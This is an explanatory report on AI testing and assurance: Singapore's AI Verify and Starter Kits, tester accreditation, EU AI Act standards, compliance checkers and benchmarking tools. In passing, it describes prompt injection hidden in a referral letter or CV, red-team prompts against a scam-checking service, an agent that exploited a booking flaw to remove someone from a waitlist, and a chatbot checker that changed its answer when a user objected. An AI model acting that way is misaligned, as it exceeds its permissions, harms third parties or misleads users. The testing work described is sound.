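Neither the launch announcement nor the accreditation terms name a regulator, buyer or court that requires any of this. IMDA gave companies a commercial reason to take part, saying that a test report could help them win customers' trust.

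### Principles, processes and evidence

The original toolkit lets a company check its own claims about an AI system. According to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), the toolkit does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias. Ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank, had already tried or commented on it.

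The toolkit applies a framework of 11 principles. Each principle has desired outcomes, processes that should achieve them, and evidence that the company carried out those processes. In one example from the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, the desired outcome under transparency is that users learn the system's purpose, limits and risks. The process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. This is a process check, so a company can satisfy it even if its customer-service staff have never read the policy.

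The toolkit also ran technical tests, but only for three of the principles. The fairness test compares results across groups of people, the explainability test estimates how much each input influenced a decision, and the robustness test checks whether the system still works when its inputs are altered. The table lists the number of process checks in the current framework and the technical tests available in 2023.

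| Principle | Process checks today | Technical test in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |

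The number of checks for a principle is a poor guide to its importance. Explainability has only one process check, but it was one of the few principles the software could test directly. The counts do show how much of the framework depends on documents, since the eight principles without a technical test in 2023 account for 89 of today's 106 checks.

In 2023 the software could test models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, such as a loan-approval model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* warned that the software could not test generative AI and set no pass or fail mark. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months after the toolkit's launch, and many companies now wanted to test chatbots. IMDA built a separate program, Project Moonshot, which appeared in 2024 and runs benchmarks and simulated attacks on language models. The process checks did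 not cover generative AI until May 2025.

### What companies chose to test

In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot required an outside firm to test an application that was live or about to go live, and it excluded process checks. Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it, and the most common choices were inaccurate answers, breaches of rules specific to the business, and harmful content.

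The AI Verify Foundation reported that testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications open to the public. A general benchmark can't show whether a company's chatbot gives correct answers about the company's refund policy. Most testers wrote questions for the particular application, and many added simulated attacks or unusual cases.

One of the applications was CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that tells people whether a message is a scam. The British firm Advai first tried to manipulate it with 300 prompts from one public benchmark and 100 from another. Advai then wrote its own 386 prompts, which included role-play, doctored content and the subtle tricks that scammers use. The benchmarks gave a quick first impression, but Advai needed its own prompts to look for weaknesses specific to the service.

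IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results. That probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it means the pilot provides evidence of how companies test and little about how well their applications performed. The participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers, and both requests shaped what came next.

### A hospital chatbot goes through the Starter Kit

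IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. It covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and it focuses on five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy, meaning false or invented answers;
- bias in decision making, meaning recommendations that are systematically unfair to some groups;
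- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with a crime;
- data leakage;
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override the application's safeguards.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to summarise patients' histories for staff and advise on how urgently each patient needs care, an example similar to one IMDA uses. Inaccuracy matters for both tasks, because the chatbot could leave out an illness or misjudge a symptom. Bias matters for the advice, because the chatbot could steer some groups towards a lower level of care. IMDA suggests that leakage and adversarial prompts may be less of a concern because only staff use the application, but it still recommends simple tests for risks that seem minor.

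That example understates the risk of adversarial prompts. Someone outside the hospital could hide an instruction in a referral letter, and the chatbot might follow it when a nurse asks for a summary. The kit describes this kind of attack, called an *indirect prompt injection*, in a later chapter.

**Setting thresholds.** IMDA sets no universal pass mark, so the hospital next sets its own. It should do this before testing, so that nobody adjusts the target to fit the results. For severe harm, the kit recommends a "hard gate", a limit that the application may never cross in the tests. The hospital could require that the chatbot never give a routine appointment to a test patient with signs of a heart attack. For ordinary errors, it could use nurses as the benchmark. If they judge 96% of the test cases correctly, the chatbot should do at least as well.

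**Testing the output.** To test a summary, the hospital splits it into separate claims and compares them with a summary written by a doctor. Suppose the chatbot's summary makes 20 claims, of which 19 are correct, and the doctor's contains 25. The kit defines two measures:

precision = correct claims / claims in the chatbot's summary = 19/20 = 95%

completeness = correct claims / claims in the doctor's summary = 19/25 = 76%

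The chatbot is nearly always right about what it includes, but it left out about a quarter of what the doctor considered necessary, perhaps including an allergy. If no doctor has written a summary, the hospital can check the chatbot's claims against the patient's records. With that method, a chatbot that copied the records word for word would get perfect scores, so IMDA suggests also measuring the summary's length.

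To look for bias, the hospital could test the chatbot on 100 men and 100 women who need urgent care and count how many it identifies in each group. If it identifies 95 of the men and 85 of the women, it misses women three times as often. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so the hospital has to choose which errors to compare. It could compare false alarms instead, but here a missed emergency is worse than an unnecessary examination. The kit also describes *perturbation testing*, in which the tester changes one detail, such as a name that suggests a patient's ethnicity, and checks whether the advice changes. The hospital must first decide which details may properly affect the advice, since some, such as sex, can be medically relevant.

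Tests for missed patients and tests for accuracy both depend on the answers that the hospital treats as correct. If those answers record the decisions of doctors who used to underrate women's chest pain, a chatbot could match every answer and still be unfair. IMDA acknowledges this and treats the fairness of the hospital's answers as a separate ethical question.

**Testing the components.** A correct answer can hide a fault inside the application. Many chatbots look up documents before they reply, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The kit compares this to an open-book exam, in which a student may open the book at the wrong chapter or find the right chapter and misread it. If the hospital's chatbot gives an adult the right advice after consulting the guidelines for children, it passes the output test but may give the next adult the wrong advice. Testers can catch this by checking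 which documents the chatbot retrieved. They can also test the filters and standing instructions separately, or switch off one component at a time to see what changes.

Suppose the chatbot judges 490 of 500 cases correctly, or 98%, which is better than the nurses did. Nine of the ten errors are needless urgent appointments, but the tenth gives a heart-attack patient a routine one, so the chatbot fails the hard gate. Even where there is no hard gate, IMDA tells organisations to read the failures before accepting a good average. They may then tighten a threshold, or relax it if the failures are harmless, but they must record their reasons.

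The kit is sensible advice for a hospital that wants to find faults, but it is less useful for comparing hospitals. One hospital could set its threshold at 90% and another at 99%, and both could truthfully report that they had followed the kit and passed.

Default thresholds may fill this gap. Singapore's Government Technology Agency runs Litmus, a service that government agencies can use to test chatbots with 1,600 prompts. Its default threshold is 95% safe responses, which would allow 80 unsafe ones, but a single piece of harmful specialist advice calls for an investigation whatever the total. Agencies can change the threshold. IMDA presents the 95% figure as an example of a well-chosen threshold, and companies that need a figure may copy it, as a data scientist did with the 80% threshold in IBM's fairness toolkit.

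### How much a clean result proves

IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, with more for riskier applications. Small tests often miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a hundred, the chance that it gets through 100 prompts without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A footnote in the kit overstates how reliably a benchmark can detect rare failures. It gives roughly 10,000 prompts as enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If failures are independent, that many prompts would reveal at least one failure only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. IMDA's advice to supplement benchmarks with *red teaming*, in which people or programs actively search for failures, is therefore more important than the footnote suggests.

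Some of the ready-made tests also cover less than their names suggest. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists the tests that Project Moonshot can run. The one for specialised medical advice uses 25 prompts to check whether any advice the chatbot gives comes with a disclaimer, so a wrong dose followed by "please consult a doctor" could pass. Another language model grades the answers. IMDA warns that such graders can make the same errors in interpreting content as the systems they test, and it wants human experts to check a sample.

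The kit mainly covers text applications before they go into service. It leaves out conventional performance testing and broader cybersecurity, which companies are meant to handle separately, and it leaves images, audio and AI agents for later. Its tests also can't establish whether patients do better once nurses start using the chatbot. A nurse who sees a good summary may stop reading the full record, but the test would measure only whether the summary was accurate.

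### When the chatbot can act

Suppose the hospital now lets the chatbot book appointments, which makes it an *agent*, a system that uses other software to carry out tasks. A test of the output would check whether the patient got an appointment, but it might miss that the agent cancelled somebody else's to make room.

*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, used this example when he announced the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems on 14 October 2026.

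With the new kit, testers examine an agent's result and how the agent reached it, including the tools it used, the information it opened and the decisions it made. They also check whether it took unauthorised actions, whether it respected its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) sets out four steps: identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest the agent. In the hospital's case, the logs would show the cancelled appointment.

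Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was already developing guidelines for testing agents when it published the first kit. More than 20 companies that build, use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, contributed to the result, along with government agencies and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

### A proposed international standard

The 2022 launch announcement listed international standards among the project's aims. Four years later Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a method for testing generative AI with benchmarks and red teaming. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release with IMDA, traces the proposal to the AI Verify toolkit and the Starter Kit.

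The agency that wrote the tools helped to propose the standard and has publicly linked them to it, whereas in most of the earlier cases it took investigation to find out whether a tool had shaped a rule. Other countries can still change the text. More than 35 national bodies were due to attend the April meeting where the committee discussed it, and the summary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says the standard is based on two other ISO/IEC standards.

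In June 2026 the project was still at an early stage. ISO lists it as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing, rather than a full international standard. Its title limits it to "text-to-text" systems, so it will not cover image generators or much of what the October kit checks in agents.

An ISO document is voluntary until a law or a contract refers to it. It would still help the Starter Kit's methods spread to other countries, because a buyer in Germany or Brazil is more likely to require an ISO document than guidelines from a Singapore agency.

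### Accreditation for testers

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is meant to help organisations, such as a hospital that wants its chatbot tested, judge whether an outside testing firm is competent. The Foundation examines a firm's finances, staffing, track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore. It also checks the firm's technical methods against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

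In October 2026 the Foundation accredited its first testers: Resaro, Vulcan, PwC Singapore, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech. All five are also listed as testers in the 2025 pilot. IMDA thanks three of them in the Starter Kit for their help, and Resaro is a premier member of the Foundation that accredited it. This need not mean favouritism, since few firms had experience of this work and the pilot was one of the main places to get it. But firms that helped develop a standard will usually find it easier to meet, and a newcomer with a different method may have to explain it in the kit's terms.

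The Foundation accredits firms as able to assess a documented scope of risks, but accreditation does not certify that any tested system is safe. The scope excludes new risks that emerge later, changes made after the test, differences in how a customer deploys the system, and problems with connected third-party software. The customer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk. Ng said that accreditation covers specific skills and does not mean that a firm can test every type of AI system.

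A busy purchasing manager may not read those conditions. If hospitals and banks start to ask suppliers for a report from an accredited tester, suppliers will need one to sell, and the Starter Kit will gain authority by the third legal route. The Foundation already offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers. With only five firms on the list since October, it is too early to tell whether buyers will insist on such a report.

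The British government considered accreditation in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, and decided to wait. It compared certifying individual professionals, certifying the assessment process, and accrediting firms. It preferred to build a profession first, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later support certification. Accrediting firms depends on agreed standards to judge them by, which the government thought were not ready.

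Singapore went ahead with a guideline that was nine months old. Customers there now have some help in choosing a tester, while British customers must mostly judge for themselves. The British approach is less likely to fix an immature method in place. Singapore has limited that risk by making testing firms renew their accreditation every year, when the Foundation can apply newer criteria. However, a firm that has trained its staff on five risks will have little reason to ask for a different list.

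### The toolkit for banks

Financial firms face more pressure than the hospital because the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, supervises them. In 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on how firms should manage AI risks. It later published the MindForge AI Risk Management Toolkit, which it developed with 24 banks and other financial institutions, including HSBC, Citi, UBS and DBS.

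QA Financial, a trade publication for software testers, reports that the toolkit contains a handbook and industry case studies. The handbook has four parts, which match the proposed guidelines: scope and oversight, risk management, life-cycle management of AI systems, and supporting resources. A bank following the handbook would record who is responsible for each AI system, where the bank uses it, how serious its risks are, and what controls apply from development to monitoring.

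MindForge therefore has more official weight than the Starter Kit, even though it is a guide and not a law. A bank that organises its records in the handbook's four parts can answer a supervisor who asks about those subjects, while a bank with a different system would have to show how the two correspond. MAS produced both the toolkit and the guidelines and aligned the toolkit with its own proposal, so the toolkit did not shape the guidelines by coming first.

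QA Financial argues that policy statements will no longer be enough and that MAS will judge banks by whether they can prove their controls work. Supervisors may come to use the handbook that way, but a bank can document an inventory, a named owner and a risk rating without measuring how its AI system behaves. The handbook therefore allows the kind of compliance that Edelman found in employers' grievance procedures. A risk officer at Prudential called the handbook "a benchmark not only for Singapore, but for markets across the region". Prudential helped to write it, so the remark is better evidence of the authors' ambitions than of other countries' plans.

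### Whether the tests have narrowed what people check

Critics of early toolkits would expect testers to concentrate on what the tool covers and neglect the rest, and part of Singapore's record fits that prediction. The 2022 toolkit could test fairness, but the 2025 draft Starter Kit listed only four risks and left out bias in decisions. Project Moonshot's documentation still describes four risks, and its Starter Kit menu has no test for bias, so a company that runs only the tests on that menu will not find out whether its chatbot treats men and women differently.

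The list of risks has also grown. IMDA consulted on the draft until 25 June 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*, and added bias as a fifth risk in the final version. IMDA says it did so because companies increasingly use generative AI to make recommendations. One pilot participant, a Taiwanese maker of hiring software, had already tested its product for bias, using the impact ratio from New York's law. The kit for agents followed nine months later. Moonshot's menu also omits bias for a defensible reason, because IMDA considers that each use needs its own definition of fairness and that no general benchmark would fit.

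There is little evidence that the kit has displaced other testing. The Foundation started the pilot because most testing effort went into the underlying models rather than the applications companies built on them, so the kit seems to have added checks where there had been few. The government has also looked beyond the kit's five risks. In 2026 it signed agreements with Microsoft (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and Anthropic (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*) on evaluating the most capable models. Tests for loss of human control are part of that separate work. A record of what individual companies tested before and after January 2026 is missing.

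Gaps in the kits would matter more if testing became compulsory. In September 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October the government was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). If it writes binding rules, its drafters will have two Starter Kits and a list of accredited firms available, and someone will have to argue for including any risk the kits omit.

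## Compliance checkers and test suites for the EU AI Act

Singapore wrote tests for AI before it had a law requiring them, whereas the EU passed the law first. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes detailed duties on *high-risk* systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or assess borrowers, but most of the standards that should explain how to meet those duties are still drafts. In the meantime, companies can use free software, including test suites that score language models and online questionnaires that identify which rules apply to a company.

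### Duties without standards

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the main requirements for a high-risk system. The company that develops it, called the *provider*, must manage risks, govern its data, write a technical file, keep logs, instruct customers, allow for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is general, and Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover.

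The duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators' reasons included the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A company that sells the first unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

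The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). At the time of that update, the Official Journal had cited one standard, EN 18286, and the rest were still in development. EN 18286 took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

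CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a set of requirements for a provider's quality management system. The standard therefore covers how a company organises its work, the subject of Article 17, and doesn't set an error rate for any product. The CEN-CENELEC drafts that deal more directly with Articles 9 to 15 include *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to national members for comment in May; *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging; and *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, which is forecast for publication in January 2027.

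CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains an exceptional measure the two bodies adopted to save time. If a draft gets a positive result at the comment stage, they can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This is a reasonable response to a missed deadline, but the first version, which companies will build their procedures around, may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

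### Why a private standard has legal force

The European Commission noted in its revised request to the standards bodies that the AI Act's presumption of conformity can extend to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice determine the other legal effects of citation.

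The first case, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose after a youth centre in Dublin cracked. An Irish builder had laid crushed rock under it that contained pyrite, a mineral that can cause the ground to swell. The dispute partly depended on a European standard for such material, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a document written by a private body. The EU court said it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law. The Commission requests such standards, supervises the work and decides whether to cite them there.

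The court also limited the presumption to helping manufacturers sell their products across Europe. The presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock was good enough under a sales contract. By the same reasoning, a company whose hiring software meets every AI standard could probably still lose a discrimination case brought by a rejected applicant.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The court annulled the refusal because people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to give their texts away. A website still sells the draft standard on logging.

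The ruling concerned the text of standards already in use, but critics of the AI standards also object to the drafting process. According to a complaint summarised by the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, the committee's membership and minutes were not public and big technology companies dominated it. This resembles Bamberger's objection that experts settle the meaning of a law in private. Anjinho (2026), the current ombudsman, asked in April whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency. The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case details published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nonetheless reports a request for more openness.

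### A study of 12 checkers

A company that can't wait for the standards, or can't afford a lawyer, may try an online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) is the first systematic comparison of these tools. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, and found 45 checkers in September 2025. They kept the 12 that were open to the public, actually assessed compliance, had a noticeable number of users and followed the final text of the Act.

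Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires, and in six of those the next question depends on the previous answer. Two are chatbots. Of the remaining two, one runs benchmarks on a language model and the other compares a model's documentation with a checklist drawn from the Act.

The researchers wrote six test scenarios, each meant to lead to a different part of the law:

| Scenario | Correct category |
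|---|---|
| Recognising employees' emotions at work | Prohibited |
| Screening job applicants' CVs | High-risk |
| A shop's customer-service chatbot | Transparency duties |
| Selling access to a general-purpose model | Duties for general-purpose models |
| An email spam filter | Minimal risk |
| A model used only for research | Outside the Act |

They ran all six through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. Separately, they checked which of 18 selected articles each of the 12 tools covered. Ten tools covered both the prohibited practices in Article 5 and the definition of high-risk systems in Article 6. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15.

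A questionnaire can establish in a few clicks that a program is for hiring, but checking whether its training data were suitable would require documents and test results. The programmers therefore started with classification, which was easier to check. Some of the tools are offered only for classification, so it would be unfair to fault them for not checking more.

Checkers can even misclassify a system. The questionnaire TÜV Risk Navigator treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban covers only remote identification by law enforcement in public places. A private company with a lawful use had to answer, inaccurately, that none of the listed practices applied. A chatbot called EU AI Act Insight gave different answers to the same prompt, "prohibited" with the model GPT-4o and "high-risk" with GPT-5. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones would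 probably do better. In another conversation, a checker changed its classification after the user objected, which a company can exploit if it dislikes its first result.

The reports also tended to be vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", although some uncertainty is appropriate when the law depends on facts the tool doesn't have. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 (76%) gave no instruction that a user could carry out. If plain statements of a legal duty also count as useful, the share of unhelpful sentences falls to 15%.

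The most popular tool is the checker on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The institute reports more than 150,000 users a month, and a web-traffic company estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. These figures don't measure how many people finish the questions or act on the answers.

The study has other limits. The researchers collected only one report for each combination of questionnaire and scenario, and they did not establish a definitive legal answer to check every result against. Two annotators settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed. "Covering" an article is also a generous measure, because a chatbot can mention almost any article if asked about it. The paper still gives August 2026 as the start date for most duties.

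### From the questions to the label

Suppose Katrin runs a ten-person company in Leipzig that sells software for ranking job applicants, a case much like the study's second scenario. She fills in a typical questionnaire, which covers whether her product is an AI system or a general-purpose model, where it will be used, what it is for, whether customers are in the EU, and whether it performs sensitive functions such as biometric identification. She answers that it is an AI system, that employers in Germany will use it to rank candidates, and that it uses no biometric data.

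A good checker will label the program high-risk. This is correct, because the Act lists software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses. The report may add that she has duties as a provider. She would reasonably expect to hear next whether her program meets them, but the questions she answered can't establish that:

| Article | What Katrin needs to find out | Checkers covering it, of 12 | Questionnaires covering it, of 8 |
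|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | How could the program harm applicants, and who reviews this after each update? | 5 | 1 |
| 10, data | Do the past hiring decisions used for training favour one group? | 5 | 1 |
| 11, technical file | Could an inspector understand how she built and tested it? | 5 | 1 |
| 12, logs | Can anyone trace how the program produced a particular ranking? | 4 | 1 |
| 13, instructions | Do employers know when the rankings are unreliable? | 5 | 1 |
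| 14, human oversight | Can a recruiter understand a ranking and overrule it? | 5 | 1 |
| 15, accuracy and security | How often is it wrong, and can hidden text in a CV fool it? | 4 | 0 |

None of the six branching questionnaires covers any of these seven articles, and none of the eight questionnaires asks for documentation. Half of them also issue reports that don't identify the user as either a provider, like Katrin, or a *deployer*, such as an employer that uses her program. Providers and deployers have different duties, so an employer could spend money on a technical file that Katrin must produce and neglect its own duty to supervise the rankings.

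The gap matters more for Katrin than for the maker of a medical device. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Katrin will carry out her own conformity assessment, so she can start selling without anyone independent noticing that she went no further than the label.

### The Commission's own checker

The Future of Life Institute and the European Commission each have a branching online questionnaire called "EU AI Act Compliance Checker". The Institute's was online first, and the Commission's is on its AI Act help site. The Commission may have copied the private tool, but the timing and the similarities don't prove that it did.

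The evidence for copying is weak. The name is purely descriptive, and the shared structure most likely comes from the Act itself, which sorts systems by risk. Anyone who turned it into a questionnaire would probably ask similar things in a similar order. The two tools also differ where a copy would probably match. The Commission's reports identify the user's role and distinguish systems from models, but the institute's reports do neither. The institute's tool covers deployers' duties and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but the Commission's tool omits both.

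Both questionnaires leave out Articles 9 to 15. The omission matters more in the Commission's tool, because a small company may reasonably assume that an official checker's questions cover everything important. About three-quarters of the text in the tool's reports lists obligations, so Katrin would at least learn that she has obligations.

### COMPL-AI and a bank's dashboard

Unlike the questionnaires, COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools in the study, connects the Act's principles to measurements of language models. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI developed it. They derived 18 technical requirements and linked 12 of them to public benchmarks. The 12 include resistance to cyberattacks, privacy, fairness and toxicity. The other six include explainability and *corrigibility*, meaning whether people can correct a system, because experts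 have not agreed on a technical definition of either. Its developers say COMPL-AI is not official software for auditing legal compliance.

They are right, because a benchmark measures a general ability, while the law applies to a particular product. Researchers typically use Adult, a fairness data set from the 1994 US census, to see whether predictions of people's income differ by sex or race. If Katrin built her program on a language model with an excellent score, she would know something about the model, but she would still have to test whether her program's rankings put qualified women below less qualified men.

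The French bank BNP Paribas has brought COMPL-AI into its internal approvals. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that runs the COMPL-AI benchmarks and shows the results to staff who don't write code. Previously, an engineer ran the tests and brought a summary slide to the meeting. When one reviewer asked why a model had scored 0.50 on disclosing that it is an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant answers. With VERA, the reviewer can click on the score to see the benchmarks and a sample response.

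The dashboard also displays an overall "Trust Factor" out of 100. For Mistral 7B, one of four models the researchers tested, the calculation was:

| Requirement | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cyberattacks | 35% | 0.500 | 17.5 |
| Toxicity | 25% | 0.596 | 14.9 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 14.6 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 20.0 |
| **Total** | | | **67.0** |

All four models had the same scores for privacy and robustness. The privacy test scanned a set of artificial bank documents and never examined the model. The robustness score came from a simpler substitute check because the normal test could not run on that setup. More than half of Mistral's 67 points therefore don't distinguish it from the other models. The dashboard marks the substitute check, and Quériaux and colleagues disclose all this and call the total a navigation aid rather than a verdict, but a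 manager who is short on time will look at the total first.

In a small user study of VERA, the ten participants together got 27 of 60 answers right using the raw files and 42 using the dashboard. But they did worse with the dashboard when counting how many benchmarks had actually run. Seven got this right from the raw files, and only three did with the dashboard. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the results may not hold for the compliance staff who are supposed to use VERA.

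### Governance-as-Code

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) addresses the articles that most checkers omit. It sets out 43 pass-or-fail criteria for systems that generate text. Checks for these criteria run automatically before each release and while the system is in use, and each result goes into a record organised by article of the Act.

To automate Article 15, they had to turn "appropriate" robustness into a number. Their rule is:

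threshold = the higher of (minimum) and (claimed level − permitted drop)

Suppose a lender's technical file claims that its advice chatbot resists 95% of attacks. The lender permits a drop of 3 points and uses a minimum of 90%, taken from a published benchmark. The threshold is then 92%, the stricter of the two limits, so a release that resists 91% of attacks fails. The program stores the claimed rate, the permitted drop and the minimum with their sources, so an inspector can dispute them.

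This improves on software that hides such choices in its code, but the choices may still be poor, and recording the numbers helps only if somebody with the power to object reads them. A modest claim makes the test easier. If the lender had claimed only 88%, the threshold would have fallen to 90% and the same release would have passed. The lender also chooses the benchmark that supplies the minimum.

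Bias in free text is harder to measure than resistance to attacks. Paul and Nandy use eight *proxies*, measurable features that stand in for bias, such as how cautious the advice sounds, how many firm recommendations it makes and how hard it is to read. The program changes only one detail of each question, such as the customer's apparent age or income, as in the perturbation tests in Singapore's Starter Kit. The chatbot passes if none of the eight features differs between the answers by more than chance would explain. Paul and Nandy call the proxies "a floor on checkability, not a ceiling" and acknowledge that they will miss other kinds of bias.

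Another weakness of the test is that a large difference between groups can look like chance with only 20 questions, though 2,000 would probably expose it. A company that wants to pass therefore has a reason to ask fewer questions, unless someone sets a minimum. Paul and Nandy used 500 in their trial and found significant differences in three of the eight features.

That trial involved a financial advice chatbot that a team of lawyers and engineers had also audited by hand. The program found all eight problems the team had confirmed, and the work took 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing flagged failures. In one case, staff had rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks, and the chatbot's rate of invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks. An automatic comparison of the old and new collections caught the first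 change. In a second trial, on a program that writes marketing copy, the results again matched the manual audit.

Two systems are a small sample, and the agreement shows only that the code can apply one reading of the Act as people do. A court might read the Act differently, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge. They wrote for companies facing the August 2026 deadline, which legislators have since moved to December 2027 for a credit chatbot like the one they tested. The marketing program's main legal fault, its failure to mark text as AI-generated, falls under a separate rule that already applies.

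The delay gives companies time to replace the thresholds with official ones. Paul and Nandy keep the thresholds outside the program's main code, so a company could adopt a harmonised standard's figures by changing its settings. For a company that wants to undo them, early choices are therefore easier to reverse than the version numbers written into the EU's signature rules.

### Private certificates

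Companies can also pay BSI, the British standards organisation, to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. BSI's auditors mostly check processes, examining policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. Katrin could pass by showing that she has a sound procedure for testing her program for bias and follows it, without reaching any particular result.

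The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that works on insurance for AI agents, has written a standard called AIUC-1 that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It combines a review of documents with technical tests of the agent. AIUC presents it as a counterpart to SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's data security that accountants prepare using criteria from the AICPA, their American professional body.

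Neither certificate creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Official Journal doesn't cite either standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't create that presumption either. A certificate could still become hard to avoid if large customers refused to buy without one, as many already do with SOC 2.

### What is missing and what has been lost

Katrin could combine several of these tools, since each covers something that another leaves out:

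| Question | Questionnaires | COMPL-AI | Governance-as-Code | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system high-risk? | Yes | No | Assumes the answer | No |
| Does it meet Articles 9 to 15? | One of eight covers most of them | Partly, for the language model | Yes, by its own criteria | Covers the company's procedures |
| Is the company's quality management adequate? | Outside the study | No | No | Yes |
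| Must the company register the system? | Two of eight cover this | No | No | No |

The most serious of these well-documented omissions is that the most accessible tools cover the least demanding part of the law. A larger company can hire engineers to run Governance-as-Code, but Katrin is more likely to use a free questionnaire and get a correct label without having her product examined.

Tao and colleagues warn that checkers may create a "false sense of compliance", but they did not track what users did afterwards, so their study doesn't show whether checkers replace legal review. Some companies may skip a review because a questionnaire seemed reassuring. Others would never have paid for one, and even a bare label helps them, because they learn from it that they have duties at all. Inspectors can't yet have replaced their own checks with these reports, since the high-risk duties don't apply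 until December 2027.

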